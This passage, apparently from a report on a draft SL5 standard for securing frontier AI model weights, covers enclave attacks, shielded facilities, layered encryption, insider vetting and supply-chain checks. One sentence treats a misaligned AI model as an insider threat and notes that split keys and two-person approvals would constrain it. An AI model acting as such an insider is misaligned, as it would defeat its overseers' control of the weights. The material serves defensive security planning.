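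SecurityWeek reports that the researchers could extract secret keys from both Intel's and AMD's protected environments. Some were attestation keys, which the researchers say can also compromise NVIDIA's GPU protection (The Hacker News, 2025). An attacker with these keys can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. A key management service that accepts the forged attestation might then send that machine the key that decrypts the weights, even if the GPU itself has no flaw.

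AMD says it doesn't plan any mitigations for this attack because physical attacks are out of scope for its product (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Intel (2025) likewise said the research didn't change its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope.

That position makes sense for most cloud customers, whose main worry is hackers and who can rely on the datacenter's guards. It isn't enough for SL5, where the attacker may bribe a technician or plant one. Guards, locks and escorts would make these attacks much harder, but RAND wants each layer of security to hold even if the others fail. If the chip's protection works only as long as nobody touches the server, it depends on the guards and isn't an independent layer.

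These attacks strengthen the case for designs in which the host CPU never holds the keys or the readable weights. They targeted the CPU's protections, so they would gain an attacker much less against such a design. Accelerators may not withstand similar attacks, though, and still need testing against attackers who have physical access and far more than $1,000 to spend.

### Why companies have to ask years ahead

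Chip makers have to design most of these features into the silicon before tapeout, when they send the finished design to the factory. The features also take years to develop, so Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to state their requirements while vendors are still working out a chip's architecture.

Software often can't make up for protections missing from the hardware, as encryption between chips shows. Ascend-CC encrypted data on the accelerator's general-purpose cores at up to 6.1 gigabytes per second. Each Rubin GPU can exchange 3,600 gigabytes per second with other GPUs, almost 600 times as much. Only dedicated circuits could plausibly encrypt that much data without slowing the system badly. Tamper protection also has to be built into the physical product.

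Some other features might not have to wait for a new generation of chips. Ascend-CC added memory isolation and sequence checks to an existing chip by changing its firmware, though this worked only because the chip already had a root of trust and hardware for controlling access to its memory. An AI company would need the manufacturer's cooperation to make such a change, because a secure accelerator accepts only firmware that its manufacturer has signed.

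The draft also asks companies to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. They should confirm that the host can't read protected memory, that attestations are valid and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Contracts have to allow for these tests, which is another reason to start early.

Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. If they aren't, a company that wants SL5 by 2028 or 2029 would have to combine the best chips on the market with fused kernels, and rely more on the bandwidth limit and keeping people away from the machines.

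## How are the building and its links defended?

The draft SL5 standard borrows from governments' long experience of keeping outsiders away from secret machines. US intelligence agencies handle their most closely held material in sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). These are rooms or whole buildings designed so that outsiders can't walk in, listen in or pick up signals from the equipment. Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), in force since 2010, and its technical standards set the rules for their walls, doors, alarms, soundproofing and electronic emissions.

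### What the draft takes from SCIFs

Thiergart and colleagues divide a site into Red Zones, which follow the ICD 705 rules, and Black Zones, which have no network path to anything SL5 protects. Both can be in the same building. Their draft replaces "classified information" with covered models and other secrets the company has chosen to protect, and government clearances with the company's own highest staff tier. The company's chief security officer or site security manager approves the finished Red Zone, whereas the government approves real SCIFs.

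Every machine and office connected to the SL5 Network has to be in a Red Zone, including a researcher's desk in San Francisco. Read literally, the rule that everyone below the highest tier needs a constant escort applies to that office too. A company with several hundred researchers would have to clear most of them at the top tier or keep escorts in the office all day. The rule makes more sense for a machine room that few people enter.

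A typical SCIF contains people, documents and office computers, while an AI datacenter contains racks that can each draw more than 100 kilowatts. Thiergart and colleagues say SL5 may need an updated version of ICD 705 with additions for AI datacenters.

### From the fence to the rack

A technician who comes to replace a cooling pump passes a perimeter fence, then the building's access controls, then a controlled area around the Red Zone. These outer layers are mainly meant to raise the chance of noticing an intruder early.

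The entrance to the Red Zone is a mantrap, a small space between two doors that can't both be open at once. Sensors detect a second person slipping in behind the first, and entry requires more than one proof of identity, so a stolen badge isn't enough. The technician leaves their phone and smartwatch outside, because the draft bans wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video conferencing equipment. All equipment inside uses cables, and any wireless parts are removed or disabled. Cleared escorts stay with the technician throughout.

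The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, including where pipes, ducts and cables pass through. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them, and they must stay shut and block radio and light signals. The walls must also meet one of two US soundproofing grades. People outside may faintly hear loud speech under the lower grade but can't understand it, while even brass music is faint or inaudible under the higher one.

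Sensors cover every way in, and motion detectors cover the space inside. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if protected material is in the open, or within 15 minutes if it is locked in government-approved containers. A running server can't go into a safe, so the five-minute limit seems right for a datacenter, unless a locked rack counts as a container.

An intruder who found readable weights and copied them at 1 gigabyte per second would have 300 gigabytes after 5 minutes, or 15 percent of a two-terabyte model, and 900 gigabytes after 15 minutes, or 45 percent. But someone who only wanted to plant a device might need less than a minute, so the alarm helps most if it goes off while the intruder is still outside the wall.

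### How computers leak information

A computer can leak data even if no one enters the building and it has no network connection. Its circuits switch electric currents on and off, and the changing currents produce electromagnetic waves, with wires acting as weak antennas. The power a chip draws also varies with what it is doing, and this variation can travel along the building's power lines. Someone with a sensitive receiver may be able to work out part of what the machine is processing from these signals. TEMPEST is the US government's name for the study and prevention of such leaks.

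Malware can make the problem worse by producing signals on purpose. In 2014, Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel used a phone to receive data from an isolated computer 1 to 7 meters away, at 13 to 60 bytes per second. A year later, they reported a range of more than 30 meters with a dedicated receiver. Even at 60 bytes per second, leaking two terabytes of weights would take over 1,000 years, so shielding matters mostly for small secrets such as encryption keys.

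A shield is a closed metal layer that reflects and absorbs radio waves. Engineers measure its effect in decibels:

reduction in power = 10^(decibels ÷ 10)

Every 10 decibels of shielding cuts the power that gets through by a factor of ten, so 30 decibels cuts it a thousandfold and 100 decibels cuts it ten-billionfold. Thiergart and colleagues cite the NSA's specification for shielded enclosures, NSA 94-106, which requires 100 decibels at most radio frequencies but much less for slowly changing magnetic fields, which are harder to block.

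In open space, a signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so a 100-decibel shield weakens a signal as much as moving the receiver 100,000 times farther away. An eavesdropper 30 meters from a shielded machine would receive about as strong a signal as one 3,000 kilometers from an unshielded machine.

Small defects can greatly weaken the shielding. If a worn door seal lets through one millionth of the power, the whole enclosure provides only 60 decibels of protection, and 10,000 times more power gets through than at 100 decibels. The company has to retest the shield after repairs, and staff have to close the doors properly every time.

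The draft asks for radio shielding in Red Zones, along with equipment that smooths out the power supply so that nobody can learn much from the power lines. It also asks for racks that process covered models in a Weight Enclave to have their own shielded enclosures. The Foundation for American Innovation found that, outside classified settings, current datacenter standards rarely recommend sufficient protection against emissions, so most commercial operators have probably had little reason to learn how to provide it.

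### Shielding a rack full of AI chips

It is uncertain how well these methods would work on racks of high-power accelerators, because the Ben-Gurion measurements used ordinary computers. A rack with dozens of accelerators uses far more power, which could produce stronger signals, but the signals from thousands of simultaneous calculations might also drown each other out. An attacker who controls the software could prevent this by making many chips work in step.

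Data can enter and leave a shielded rack through optical fiber, which doesn't conduct electricity. Power and cooling are harder to supply. Power cables need filters that can handle very large currents and still stop faint signals.

Liquid cooling probably helps with shielding, because pipes need much smaller openings in the shield than air vents do. Removing 100 kilowatts of heat from a rack takes about 5.5 cubic meters of air per second, but only 1.6 liters of water per second, if either warms by 15 degrees Celsius.

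However, water lets lower-frequency radio waves into the pipes. A metal pipe 2.5 centimeters wide blocks radio waves below about 7 gigahertz when filled with air, but only those below about 0.8 gigahertz when filled with water. Water also absorbs radio waves, especially at higher frequencies, so the net effect depends on the pipe's length and width and on the coolant. A company should measure this effect on a prototype before it orders a thousand racks.

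### Protecting the links between sites

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues describes two defenses for data that leaves a Red Zone. The first is a protected distribution system, a cable inside hardened conduit with tamper alarms. Ordinary SCIF rules require this only for unencrypted traffic, but the draft requires it for all Weight Enclave traffic that leaves the Red Zone, including encrypted traffic and traffic between buildings.

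Encryption keeps an eavesdropper from reading the traffic but not from recording it, and a recording could be read later if someone breaks the encryption. The conduit makes the traffic harder to record. A company can't guard a cable across a continent the way it can guard a conduit across its own campus.

Connections between facilities therefore rely on the second defense, a pair of encryptors from different suppliers. They work in series:

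1. The first encryptor at the sending site scrambles the data.
2. The second one scrambles the result again, with a different key.
3. The data cross the outside cable.
4. At the other site, a matching pair removes the two layers in reverse order.

An attacker who finds a flaw in the outer encryptor sees only the encrypted output of the inner one. The NSA calls this use of two layers of encryption the "Rule of Two". It protects against one manufacturer's mistakes, such as a firmware bug or careless key storage. The encryptors must also pass FIPS 140-3, a US government validation, at Level 3 of 4, which includes some protection against physical tampering.

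The weights of covered models travel between sites on physical media, so an attacker who could read the long-distance links would mostly get research results, code, conversations with models and any lower-risk models the company sent over them, all of which could still be valuable.

### The cryptography warning of December 2026

Buying the two encryptors from different suppliers doesn't help if both rely on the same flawed mathematics. This became a practical concern on December 2, 2026, when the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They judged that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. The NSA separately urged operators of classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods meant to withstand quantum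 computers.

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are "in the underlying mathematics", so any product that uses the affected schemes has them, even if it was built without mistakes. The companies didn't disclose their methods or name the affected schemes, but they said that NIST's post-quantum standards are not among them.

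As of December 5, no official statement had identified the schemes. The NSA's guidance tells operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that protect websites and sign software. But it doesn't say that anyone has broken or weakened them, according to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*. None of these methods was approved for national security systems anyway, so the list could partly restate older rules. NIST's December 3 statement named no algorithms, as the privacy researcher Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*.

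Others have tried to supply the missing information. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) worked from the wording of the government texts. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said the company had received a briefing. Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* reports that nobody had told the browser maker the nature of the discoveries, but it understood there had been a substantial advance against at least one widely used public-key system.

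Public-key systems let two machines agree on a secret key over an open line, or let one machine sign data so others can check where it came from. RSA and elliptic-curve systems are the main older types. The table shows what was publicly known about each group.

| Schemes | Signs of weakness | Signs of safety |
|---|---|---|
| 256-bit elliptic curves, such as P-256 and Curve25519 | Valsorda infers that they are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought"; a source told the security expert Bruce Schneier that P-256 is broken, according to Soghoian | None of the official statements vouches for them |
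| RSA with large keys and the bigger elliptic curve P-384 | Prince advises assuming that RSA and elliptic curves are affected, according to Soghoian | The NSA suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap, according to Matishak and Martin; Mozilla sees no immediate risk to P-384 or 4,096-bit RSA |
| The post-quantum standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Anthropic's separate papers of November 30 describe a theoretical attack | Anthropic says the undisclosed findings don't affect them |

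The evidence points most strongly to 256-bit elliptic curves, but it is indirect. Cryptographers may also call a scheme "broken" if an attack is faster than trying every key, even if the attack would still take too long to be practical.

The November papers caused some confusion because they appeared two days before the government's warning. They concern lattices, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anthropic said the new method needs a quantum computer and beats older methods only for keys much larger than anyone uses (quoted in thezvi, 2026, *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*). The work still lowered the company's long-term confidence in lattices, so it would be unwise to rely on them alone for secrets that must last for decades.

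### What the warning means for SL5

The official reassurance concerns a "widespread" threat, but an SL5 site is an unusually attractive target. Mozilla assumes that well-resourced states could now be able to break at least one common public-key system, which would be an "immediate but narrow threat" to high-value targets. A company defending against a $1 billion operation should plan as if it were one of those targets.

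The draft's two-supplier rule doesn't require the two encryptors to use different mathematics. If both use P-256 to agree on their keys, a state that can break P-256 can remove both layers with the same attack. The rule would protect much better if it also required different methods, for example ML-KEM in one encryptor and keys delivered by hand in the other.

A company with a few sites can deliver keys by hand, which would be impractical for a website with millions of visitors. Couriers already carry encrypted drives between the sites and could carry random keys too, so the encryptors wouldn't need a public-key system to agree on a key. Weaknesses in public-key systems probably don't affect the ciphers that then encrypt the data, since post-quantum standards replace only the public-key part. But the couriers and key stores would become targets, and the company would have to replace the keys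 often and destroy the old ones so that one stolen key reveals only a few days of traffic.

Signatures are the other concern, because SL5 relies on them for code, firmware and attestations. An attacker who could forge them might get a hostile program accepted as genuine, but would still have to get it into an air-gapped network. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the agency advises prioritizing firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, because they may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, so an AI company ordering chips for 2028 should ask for post-quantum signatures now.

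The air gap helps when operators can't fix a system immediately. The NSA advised isolating and monitoring such systems, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Most SL5 machines would already be isolated, which leaves the long-distance links as the most exposed part.

### Recording traffic now and reading it later

A state that can't decrypt a link's traffic today can record it and wait until it can, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Storage is cheap enough to make the recording easy. A link that runs constantly at 100 megabits per second carries about 394 terabytes a year, which would fit on 20 large hard drives. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose.

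Suppose a company installs post-quantum encryptors in June 2027 and needs its research to stay secret for three years. The traffic it sent in May 2027 used the old encryption and has to stay unreadable until May 2030. The new encryptors can't protect any recordings an attacker has already made of that traffic, so each month the company delays installation adds another month of traffic that a later breakthrough could expose.

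In June 2026, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* described this danger in terms of future quantum computers. As Mozilla understands it, the new advance is in classical cryptanalysis, meaning attacks that run on ordinary computers. If so, an attacker may not have to wait for a quantum computer.

The June order gave US agencies until 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys, and until 2031 to change their signatures. According to Soghoian, NIST now plans a faster timetable. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up their own migrations from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due earlier. The safest option for an SL5 site would be to keep sensitive traffic off long-distance links until the new encryption is in place.

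### Open questions about shields and links

Thiergart and colleagues haven't decided how strong the rack shielding should be or which TEMPEST zone class (a rating of how exposed equipment is to nearby eavesdroppers) Red Zones should have. They also don't know how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression systems that several Red Zones share. A pipe or power line between two zones could carry signals out of a zone that is otherwise well shielded.

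The draft leaves open which grade of encryptor SL5 needs for long-distance links, and whether any encryptors are good enough. Government contractors can buy models that the NSA has certified to a higher standard than FIPS 140-3. Reliability is also a problem, because a secure encryptor should cut the link when it fails rather than let unencrypted data through. With two in series, a failure in either one can stop the work. Spare encryptors would keep the link running but also give attackers more devices to compromise.

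The shielding questions should be easier to settle, because engineers can build a rack, run it at full power and measure what leaks out. A company can't test for mathematical attacks that a foreign state is keeping secret, but it can limit the damage by sending less over long-distance links or by putting its researchers and machines on the same guarded campus.

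## What can be done about insiders?

Walls, shields and encryptors keep outsiders away from the weights, but a company has to give some people access. These insiders can use their badges and passwords without setting off an alarm, and may know where the alarms are. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about many attacks but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Much of this risk comes from unintentional mistakes.

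### Five ways to get an insider

RAND describes five routes. For each one, the last column gives a measure that would probably help, taken from RAND's lists or from the draft standard.

| Route | How it works | RAND's example | What may help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery and persuasion | An employee helps for money, out of anger or out of conviction | Ana Montes, who opposed US policy in Central America, spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for over a decade | Occasional integrity tests |
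| Extortion | The attacker threatens the employee or their family | Russia allegedly threatened to kill the families of Ukrainian intelligence officers | Personal protection for key staff |
| Planted candidates | A state trains an agent, who then applies for a job | Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer, worked for Moscow | Background checks and interviews |
| Pressure through the organization | An investor or partner gains leverage and uses it to get access | The US accused Huawei of using legitimate business to steal trade secrets | Vetting of investors |
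| Access granted by the organization | The company's leaders agree to it, often secretly | The FBI's Carnivore tool monitored internet use with court permission | Keys that no executive can recover |

A spy can recruit an employee more easily by hiding who they work for. They can pose as a safety campaigner to an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast, or as a startup that pays people to try its software. An employee who reports the approach will then name the wrong culprit. A spy can also ask for a small favor, such as copying one file, and then threaten to expose the employee unless they do more.

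Planting a candidate takes longer, but a state doesn't need to train a new agent for each company. Many employers look for similar qualifications, so the agent may have been ready years before the state chose the target.

### The five sensitivity levels

Thiergart and colleagues want companies to give every position a sensitivity level, from SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on its access to covered models and critical systems, and to review these levels every year. The draft describes who belongs at the two ends of the scale and leaves the exact criteria to a separate document, the Sensitivity Levels Framework of November 2025.

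| Level | Who is in it | Vetting | Monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Staff with ordinary company access | Questionnaire and baseline checks, repeated every 18 months | Periodic criminal record checks and account audits | Nondisclosure agreement, consent to monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Defined in the framework | Questionnaire | As for SenL-1 | As for SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Defined in the framework | Questionnaire | More than SenL-2 | Also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
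| SenL-4 | Defined in the framework | Also interviews with the employee and references | More than SenL-3 | Also give notice of travel and accept the two-person rule |
| SenL-5 | Custodians of the weights | As for SenL-4, repeated every 13 months | Intensive monitoring of what they do on isolated systems | Also follow special custodian rules and accept restrictions after leaving |

The questionnaire is a "Private SF-86", modeled on the form that applicants for US security clearances use to report their past homes, jobs, finances, foreign contacts and legal troubles. The company checks the answers against all the sources a private employer may lawfully use. It also rescreens people who move to a more sensitive job or whose behavior raises concern.

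These files would be valuable to a spy, because they show who has debts or relatives abroad. Hackers based in China took security clearance forms, called SF-86s, from the US government. A company that collects such forms should guard them almost as carefully as its research.

Monitoring also covers people's behavior at work. NIST's guidance notes that long-running discontent and conflicts with coworkers often precede some kinds of insider crime, so the draft calls for security staff to work with the legal and human resources departments. They can suspend someone's access when warning signs appear.

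Most warnings will be false, though. Suppose one of 1,000 employees is a spy, and monitoring flags 80 percent of spies and 5 percent of innocent people. It will flag about 50 innocent employees, so any one flagged person has a less than 2 percent chance of being the spy. A company that treated every warning as proof of guilt would soon anger innocent employees, and people who recruit spies look for angry employees.

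### Two people and a split key

Dual authorization requires two people to approve a sensitive action. Thiergart and colleagues ask for it especially when the action involves covered models or the keys that protect them. If the action involves weights, they want at least one of the two people to be a SenL-5 custodian. They also want technology to enforce dual authorization, for example by splitting a cryptographic key.

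Suppose that the key to a drive of encrypted weights is 5820. (A real key would be far longer.)

1. A secure device picks a random number, 9316, and gives it to Alice.
2. It subtracts Alice's number from the key digit by digit, adding ten whenever the result is negative. This gives 6514, which goes to Bob. The device then erases the key.
3. To unlock the drive, Alice and Bob each enter their number into the device. It adds them digit by digit, ignoring any carried tens, and gets 5820 again.

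Alice can't learn anything about the key from her number alone, because every possible key would fit some number that Bob might hold. The same is true for Bob, so a spy who bribes only one of them learns nothing about the key.

The device is the weak point. The whole key exists there while the drive is open, so an attacker who controls the device can take the key without bribing anyone. Alice and Bob also have to check what they are approving, because if Bob enters his number whenever Alice asks, an attacker only has to bribe Alice.

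Losing either number makes the drive unreadable. Other methods let any two of three people rebuild the key, which protects against accidental loss but gives a spy three pairs to choose from instead of one. NIST suggests rotating the duty so that the same two people don't always work together, which gives them less opportunity to conspire.

Split keys and second approvals would also constrain a misaligned AI model. The draft counts such a model as a distinct kind of insider threat but leaves specific measures to later versions.

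### Linwei Ding and the Google files

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national and US permanent resident, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said he uploaded confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* The files described the chips, networking and software of Google's AI supercomputers. During that time, a Chinese startup offered to make him chief technology officer, and he later founded his own company in China.

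In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended at the time that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The trade secret convictions stand, and on September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

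So Ding stands convicted of stealing trade secrets, pending appeal, but not of espionage. The case is still a useful test of the SenL rules. A background check in 2019 couldn't have revealed job talks that began in 2022. The uploads lasted a little over 11 months, so they could have fit between two rescreenings even at SenL-5. The rules on foreign contacts and second jobs would have covered Ding's dealings in China, but they rely on employees to disclose these themselves, and prosecutors said Ding hid the ties from Google.

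Technical barriers would probably have done more. Nobody can upload files to a personal cloud account from an air-gapped network. Prosecutors also said an intern used Ding's badge several times to make it look like he was at the office while he was in China. Requiring a second proof of identity at the entrance would make this harder. But neither barrier would stop leaks by word of mouth, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some research know-how can be passed on in a brief conversation.

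Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes a description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", while Chhabria called it a "systematic, brazen effort" at sentencing. Either way, Ding got the files out with what seems to have been far less help than an OC5 operation could provide.

### How many people should have access?

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have authorized access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the company sharply cuts that number, for example to the "low tens". Others said such a cut wasn't necessary, feasible or justified.

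A simple calculation supports the first group. Suppose each person with access has an independent 1 percent chance of working for a foreign state. The chance of at least one spy is then 18 percent among 20 people and 95 percent among 300.

Requiring two people for every operation helps much more in a small group. The chance of at least two spies is under 2 percent among 20 people but about 80 percent among 300. Two spies would still have to be paired with each other, and a company can make that unlikely by choosing each pair at random. With three spies among 300 people, only about one random pair in 15,000 would be two spies. Each operation is another chance of drawing such a pair, so the company should also keep operations on the weights rare.

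The second group's concern about feasibility is reasonable. Keeping two custodians in a machine room around the clock takes 336 working hours a week, or at least nine people on 40-hour weeks. Three such sites would need 27 custodians, not counting any researchers with access.

Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as access. A researcher who sends questions to a model through a narrow interface uses the weights but can't copy them. RAND says that more restricted interfaces can greatly ease the conflict between security and productivity. A company could then let hundreds of people use a model while only a few dozen can move its weights, approve code for an enclave or change the limits on outgoing data. If the interfaces are weak, everyone who uses them should be counted as having access to the weights.

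The draft makes this distinction less clear because its escort rule for Red Zones also covers researchers' offices, which pushes people who never handle the weights toward SenL-5. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, apparently a later working version of the vetting rule, refers instead to unescorted access to Weight Enclaves, which would cover a much smaller group.

### What a private company can't find out

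A foreign agent's name may appear only in intelligence files, which a private employer can't search. Applicants also have less reason to be honest with a company, because lying on the SF-86, the government's security clearance questionnaire, is a federal crime, while someone who lies on a company's version of the form may only lose the job.

Privacy laws limit how companies can use the sources they have. In California, where most frontier AI companies have their headquarters, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone's background must tell that person what the inquiry covers and get written permission. The person can also ask for a copy of the report. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that a counterespionage specialist told the US Senate these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company shouldn't show a suspected agent what it knows.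 Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether the monitoring they describe is feasible in California or in Illinois, which restricts the use of fingerprints and face scans.

Foreign staff and offices also make screening harder. Records in another country may be incomplete, closed to employers or controlled by the state the company is worried about. The draft does not yet define equivalent screening for people who aren't US citizens.

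### Should the government clear the staff?

Thiergart and colleagues call the SenL system the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but leave open whether it is enough for SL5. The later version of the vetting rule describes a formal government partnership as the option that gives the strongest assurance. Nevo also includes personnel security in the proposed national program. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and listed help with vetting as one possible form of assistance.

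Under Just Security's proposal, the government would keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation about access. This would make up for the biggest gap in private vetting. But government clearances don't reliably stop spies either. Montes and Robert Hanssen, whom RAND's report calls the most damaging spy in the FBI's history, were both Americans working inside US intelligence.

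Clearances also take time. To meet the task force's plan to switch on SL5 within six months, a company would have to start clearing people well before it decided to make the switch. The draft allows provisional access during vetting if the company adds other safeguards, but such exceptions are riskiest in roles near the weights.

The loss of talent could be a bigger drawback. US clearances are generally open only to citizens, while roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Some of them have become citizens, but a strict citizenship rule would still exclude many of a company's best people. It would also treat them as suspects because of where they were born, and some might join a competitor abroad.

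Judging people by their conduct would be fairer than banning them by nationality. Under one US arms export rule, nationality alone doesn't bar someone from access, but companies look for regular travel to certain countries and continuing contacts or business ties there. Just Security proposes applying this approach to AI companies and reserving the most rigorous checks for the few people who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards. This seems better than a ban, though it will still fall hardest on people with family in the countries concerned.

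Government vetting would also give the state influence over who builds the most powerful models. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone, and its foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the restriction on June 30. This was an export control rather than a clearance decision, but it shows how quickly a government can cut off part of a company's staff from the models they work on.

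A government that decides who gets clearance could use that power to remove critics or place its own people near the weights. In its analysis, RAND mostly assumes the spies are foreign, but warns that companies will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets. A company that accepts government help with vetting should therefore keep the final decision on hiring, give rejected employees a way to appeal, and hold government appointees to the same two-person rule as everyone else.

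## How are suppliers and incoming data checked?

Background checks and two-person rules apply to people who work at an SL5 site, but the site also depends on thousands of people who never go there. They design its chips, write its software, build its pumps and transformers, and publish the text its models learn from. An air gap blocks network traffic but doesn't stop deliveries, so if an attacker alters a part before it ships, the company's own staff will bring it inside.

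RAND lists many supply-chain attacks. The CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and gained access to classified information from dozens of countries over many decades. Hackers got into the network of the US retailer Target through its heating and cooling system and exposed the financial information of 110 million customers. From SL3 upward, RAND therefore wants companies to secure their full supply chain, "be it software, hardware, or the air conditioners".

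### One accelerator from design to installation

Thiergart and colleagues take most of their hardware supply rules from a NIST guide, Special Publication 800-161. As a simplified illustration, the table matches these rules, and some of RAND's, to stages in the life of one accelerator.

| Stage | What an attacker could do | Checks that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Add a hidden circuit to the plans | Screening of the chip maker's developers, design review |
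| Firmware development | Slip in malicious code before the manufacturer signs it | Screening of developers, source code audit |
| Chip manufacturing | Change the circuit, or copy the identity keys that the factory puts in | List of approved manufacturers, tamper protection at the factory |
| Board assembly | Add or swap a small component | Contract terms for subcontractors, X-rays, electrical tests |
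| Shipping | Substitute a counterfeit | Checks of packaging and origin, attestation |
| Acceptance | Steer inspectors toward unaltered units | Random sampling by the buyer |
| Installation and repair | Bring in an altered spare part | Escorts, repeated inspections |

The company first needs to know who its suppliers are. NIST's basic rule covers only those that sell to the company directly, but Thiergart and colleagues want an inventory of all suppliers, with what each one provides and how risky it is. The company has no contract with most of them. For example, if it buys accelerators from a server maker, it can't give orders to the subcontractor that assembles the boards. Its contract has to require the server maker to impose the same security terms on the subcontractor, and so on down the chain. The draft also asks companies to look into fourth- and fifth-party suppliers. That may be hard.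 The University of Oxford report *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (GCSCC, 2026) describes AI supply chains as "globally distributed and increasingly opaque".

Outside developers who work on critical parts would get sensitivity levels, like the company's own staff. A chip maker with thousands of engineers may not want one customer to vet them, though a big enough customer could perhaps insist on vetting the few who write the security firmware.

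The physical inspections are best at finding crude changes. An X-ray can reveal an extra component on a circuit board, but it is much less likely to reveal a small change to a chip with more than 100 billion transistors. Electrical tests show whether the chip does what it should, but they can miss a hidden circuit that stays inactive until it receives a particular input. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who can modify a chip during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses all the other protections. The US government's Trusted Foundry program could help with some components, but private companies can use it only if they are working for the government.

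Most of these controls come from a general NIST guide, and advice specific to AI datacenters is still at an early stage. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), an initial draft, looks for threats and security gaps in AI datacenters and offers "basic recommendations".

### What a random sample can find

Thiergart and colleagues don't say how large a sample of accelerators a company should test before accepting a delivery. The right size depends on how many parts the attacker has altered. If inspection never misses an altered part, then for a large delivery:

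chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − share altered)^(sample size)

If 1 percent of the parts are altered, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of 100 is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. A sample of 300 raises this to 95 percent. But if the attacker has altered only one part among 10,000, the chance of finding it in a sample of 100 is 1 percent, and the company would have to inspect 9,500 parts to have a 95 percent chance. If the inspectors recognize an altered part only half the time, the chance with a sample of 100 falls to 39 percent when 1 percent of the parts are altered, and to 0.5 percent when only one in 10,000 is.

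Sampling therefore works well against a supplier that sells counterfeits in bulk but poorly against a careful spy, who may need to alter only one accelerator. Even if that accelerator holds only a small part of the weights, it could reveal a key.

A change to the chip's design would be in every chip, including any that inspectors sample. Comparing the chips with one another would not reveal it, so inspectors need to compare them with a trustworthy copy of the design.

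A company can run quick tests, such as checking attestations, on every accelerator it receives. It has to limit the most thorough inspections to a sample, because removing a chip's layers to look at its circuits destroys the chip. The company should choose the sample itself and guard the remaining parts, because an attacker could otherwise tamper with them after the inspection.

### Who may sell to an SL5 site?

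RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL5 calls for "strong limitations" on providers of software and hardware, such as allowing only the company itself or "an extremely reliable source" to develop them. But it is hard to tell which sources are reliable. Crypto AG's customers, for example, presumably thought it was. Developing something internally avoids this problem but requires more trust in the company's own engineers, whom a spy can also recruit.

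Software is especially hard to check because most programs include code from many strangers. In 2024, people discovered a backdoor in software used for remote logins on Linux. The maintainer of an open-source project had unknowingly included it. Attackers also replaced a package that test versions of PyTorch depended on and used it to steal sensitive data. RAND already asks at SL4 that all software meet Level 3 of SLSA, a public framework for verifying how software was built. But RAND notes that SLSA doesn't cover a program's dependencies (the other software it needs). Popular machine learning platforms have so many dependencies that RAND doubts they would pass a strict security review. A company would have to do a lot of work to secure them or write its own replacements.

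Once software has passed review, RAND wants the company to keep a read-only reference copy and frequently compare the running software with it. This catches later changes but not a backdoor already in the approved version. For critical custom-built components, Thiergart and colleagues also want the company to keep the source code, build scripts and tests so that it can maintain the components itself.

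Hardware contains software too, and RAND's SL4 benchmark requires an audit of the source code of all hardware used on devices. It calls GPUs and network cards "a particularly large gap". A company can't easily switch to another supplier, because few firms make leading accelerators. Even companies that design their own usually have someone else manufacture them. Thiergart and colleagues therefore ask for several suppliers "where feasible" and for other safeguards where it isn't.

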